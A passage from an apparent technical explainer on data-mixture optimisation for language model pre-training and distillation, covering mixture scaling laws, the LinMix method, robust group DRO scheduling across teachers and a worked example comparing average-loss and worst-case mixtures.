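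loss = E + 1/(Σ_i C_i h_i^γ_i) + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The constants come from smaller training runs. C_i measures how much domain i helps with the target, and γ_i measures how quickly that help diminishes. E is the part of the loss that remains whatever the mixture, model size or amount of data. E does not depend on the shares, so a high noise floor in the target does not affect which mixture is best.

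This formula gives the same best mixture at every scale. In a second formula, the effects of model size and data depend on the mixture, so the best proportions can change with scale. Shukor and colleagues fitted both to language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on models of 3 and 7 billion. For most text domains, the predictions were within about 1% of the actual loss, though errors reached 2.5% on computer code. The runs used for fitting took about four times as much computation as the 7-billion-parameter test run, but Shukor and colleagues report that far fewer mixtures would have been enough.

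Researchers disagree about whether small runs reliably predict large ones. Yuan and colleagues describe a case in which the ranking of domains reversed when the amount of data grew tenfold, and power laws fitted at the smaller scale predicted the wrong losses. Predictions therefore need checking at an intermediate scale before a large run.

*LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) chooses mixtures for particular benchmarks. It trains many small models on different mixtures and fits a linear regression to estimate how much each domain contributes to the benchmark score. In each small run, nearly every domain is either absent or at its maximum allowed share, which makes the separate effects easier to estimate than when all the mixtures resemble the original data. The final mixture gives each domain its maximum share, starting with the most helpful, until the training budget is used up.

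With 288 domains, the reported benchmark accuracy was on average 11% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best non-linear alternative. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the relative gains over earlier methods reached 46% on a programming benchmark and 14% on a mathematics benchmark. The models are much larger and the tasks harder than in some of the earlier studies, but the search takes a lot of computation. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, the 1,024 small models for the 288-domain experiment took nearly four times as much as one final model with a billion parameters. The same small models can be scored on several benchmarks, so this computation doesn't have to be repeated for each one.

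Their results also show that selecting data for a stated target can make the training data narrow. For HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, the linear method took as much data as it was allowed from four of 24 web topics: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. At most one other topic could have received any data. A variant that assumes diminishing returns added four more topics and gave better results. A developer who used HellaSwag as a stand-in for general ability would have unintentionally excluded science and politics from the training data.

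### Robust objectives after pre-training

Developers also use group DRO when they train an existing model further. In multi-teacher distillation, a small student model learns from several specialised teachers. The student generates answers to questions from each domain, and that domain's teacher supplies its probabilities for each token. The training loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

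*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* examines a student model with 3 billion parameters and teachers for mathematics, programming and instruction following. In one run of ordinary group DRO, the worst domain changed 52 times in 145 training steps. In more than half of the steps without a loss spike, the gap between the two worst domains was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise, so the algorithm was often responding to chance.

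A temporary spike in the programming loss, to about 30 times its usual level, raised that domain's weight from 0.30 to 0.56. The weight stayed high until the end of training, although programming was no longer the worst domain. The exponential update adds every loss to the logarithm of the weight, so one extreme value affects all later weights. With unadjusted losses, the programming domain eventually received the whole budget because its losses were naturally larger. Instruction following received almost nothing, although it had worsened the most since its best point in training.

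The proposed method limits extreme observations and changes the weights less when the differences are within the noise. It also compares each domain's loss with the lowest loss that domain has reached so far. Suppose one domain's loss falls from 1.0 to 0.2 and then rises to 0.4, while another's falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.8. Raw loss gives priority to the second domain, but the new measure gives priority to the first because its loss has doubled from its lowest point.

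This baseline requires no extra computation, but it detects only lost progress. A domain that has never improved is always at its own best level, so the worst-case part of the method does not prioritise it. The rest of the method favours domains that are still improving, so a domain that has never improved may receive little more than the minimum share. The method ranked first on most of the six benchmarks when compared with other recent ways of dividing the training budget.

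Training on human preferences raises the same problem with groups of people. Suppose a model must give the probability p that a person prefers answer X to answer Y. Everyone in the first group prefers X, while choices in the second group are evenly split. Group DRO gives p = 0.5 because the unpredictable second group alone determines its answer, as in the two-client example of Mohri and colleagues. Averaging over two groups of equal size gives p = 0.75, and minimax regret gives p = 0.8.

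Whether minimax regret is better here depends on why the second group is split. If its members are indifferent and choose at random, their unpredictability is no reason to ignore the first group. But if half of them consistently prefer Y, listing that half as a separate group would make both group DRO and minimax regret return p = 0.5, this time as a compromise between people who disagree. A baseline fitted to the whole group would treat their disagreement as noise and subtract it, so anyone using preference data needs to check who is in each group before subtracting a baseline.

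### When a worst case is still useful

A small example using the form of the scaling law above shows why it helps to know the target use. Suppose a model trains on code and prose, and code makes up a share h of the data. The part of the loss that depends on the mixture is 0.04/h for code and 0.01/(1 − h) for prose. If 90% of use will be prose, the mixture with the lowest average loss has 40% code. The mixture that minimises the larger of the two losses, after subtracting the fixed part of each, has 80% code because code benefits more from extra data.

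| Mixture chosen for | Share of code | Loss on code | Loss on prose | Average if 90% of use is prose | Average if 90% of use is code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% prose | 40% | 0.100 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| Worst case | 80% | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Knowing the target halves the average loss in this example. Even an approximate target is enough to choose the first mixture, which has the lower average loss as long as code makes up less than 40% of use. A developer with usage records from an earlier model could probably be confident that code falls below that share, and would have little reason to optimise for the worst case.

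Optimising for the worst case is easier to justify when the developer knows the intended uses but not their proportions, or when a benchmark covers only part of what the developer wants. The developer could then fit a separate prediction for each use and minimise the largest predicted excess loss. This method uses the predicted losses of the final model, whereas DoReMi uses the losses of a small proxy model. Alternatively, the developer could optimise for the main benchmark while limiting the excess loss in every other domain, which would guard against a mixture like the one chosen for HellaSwag. Both approaches require a list of the uses that matter, but writing one is usually easier than predicting how often each use will occur.
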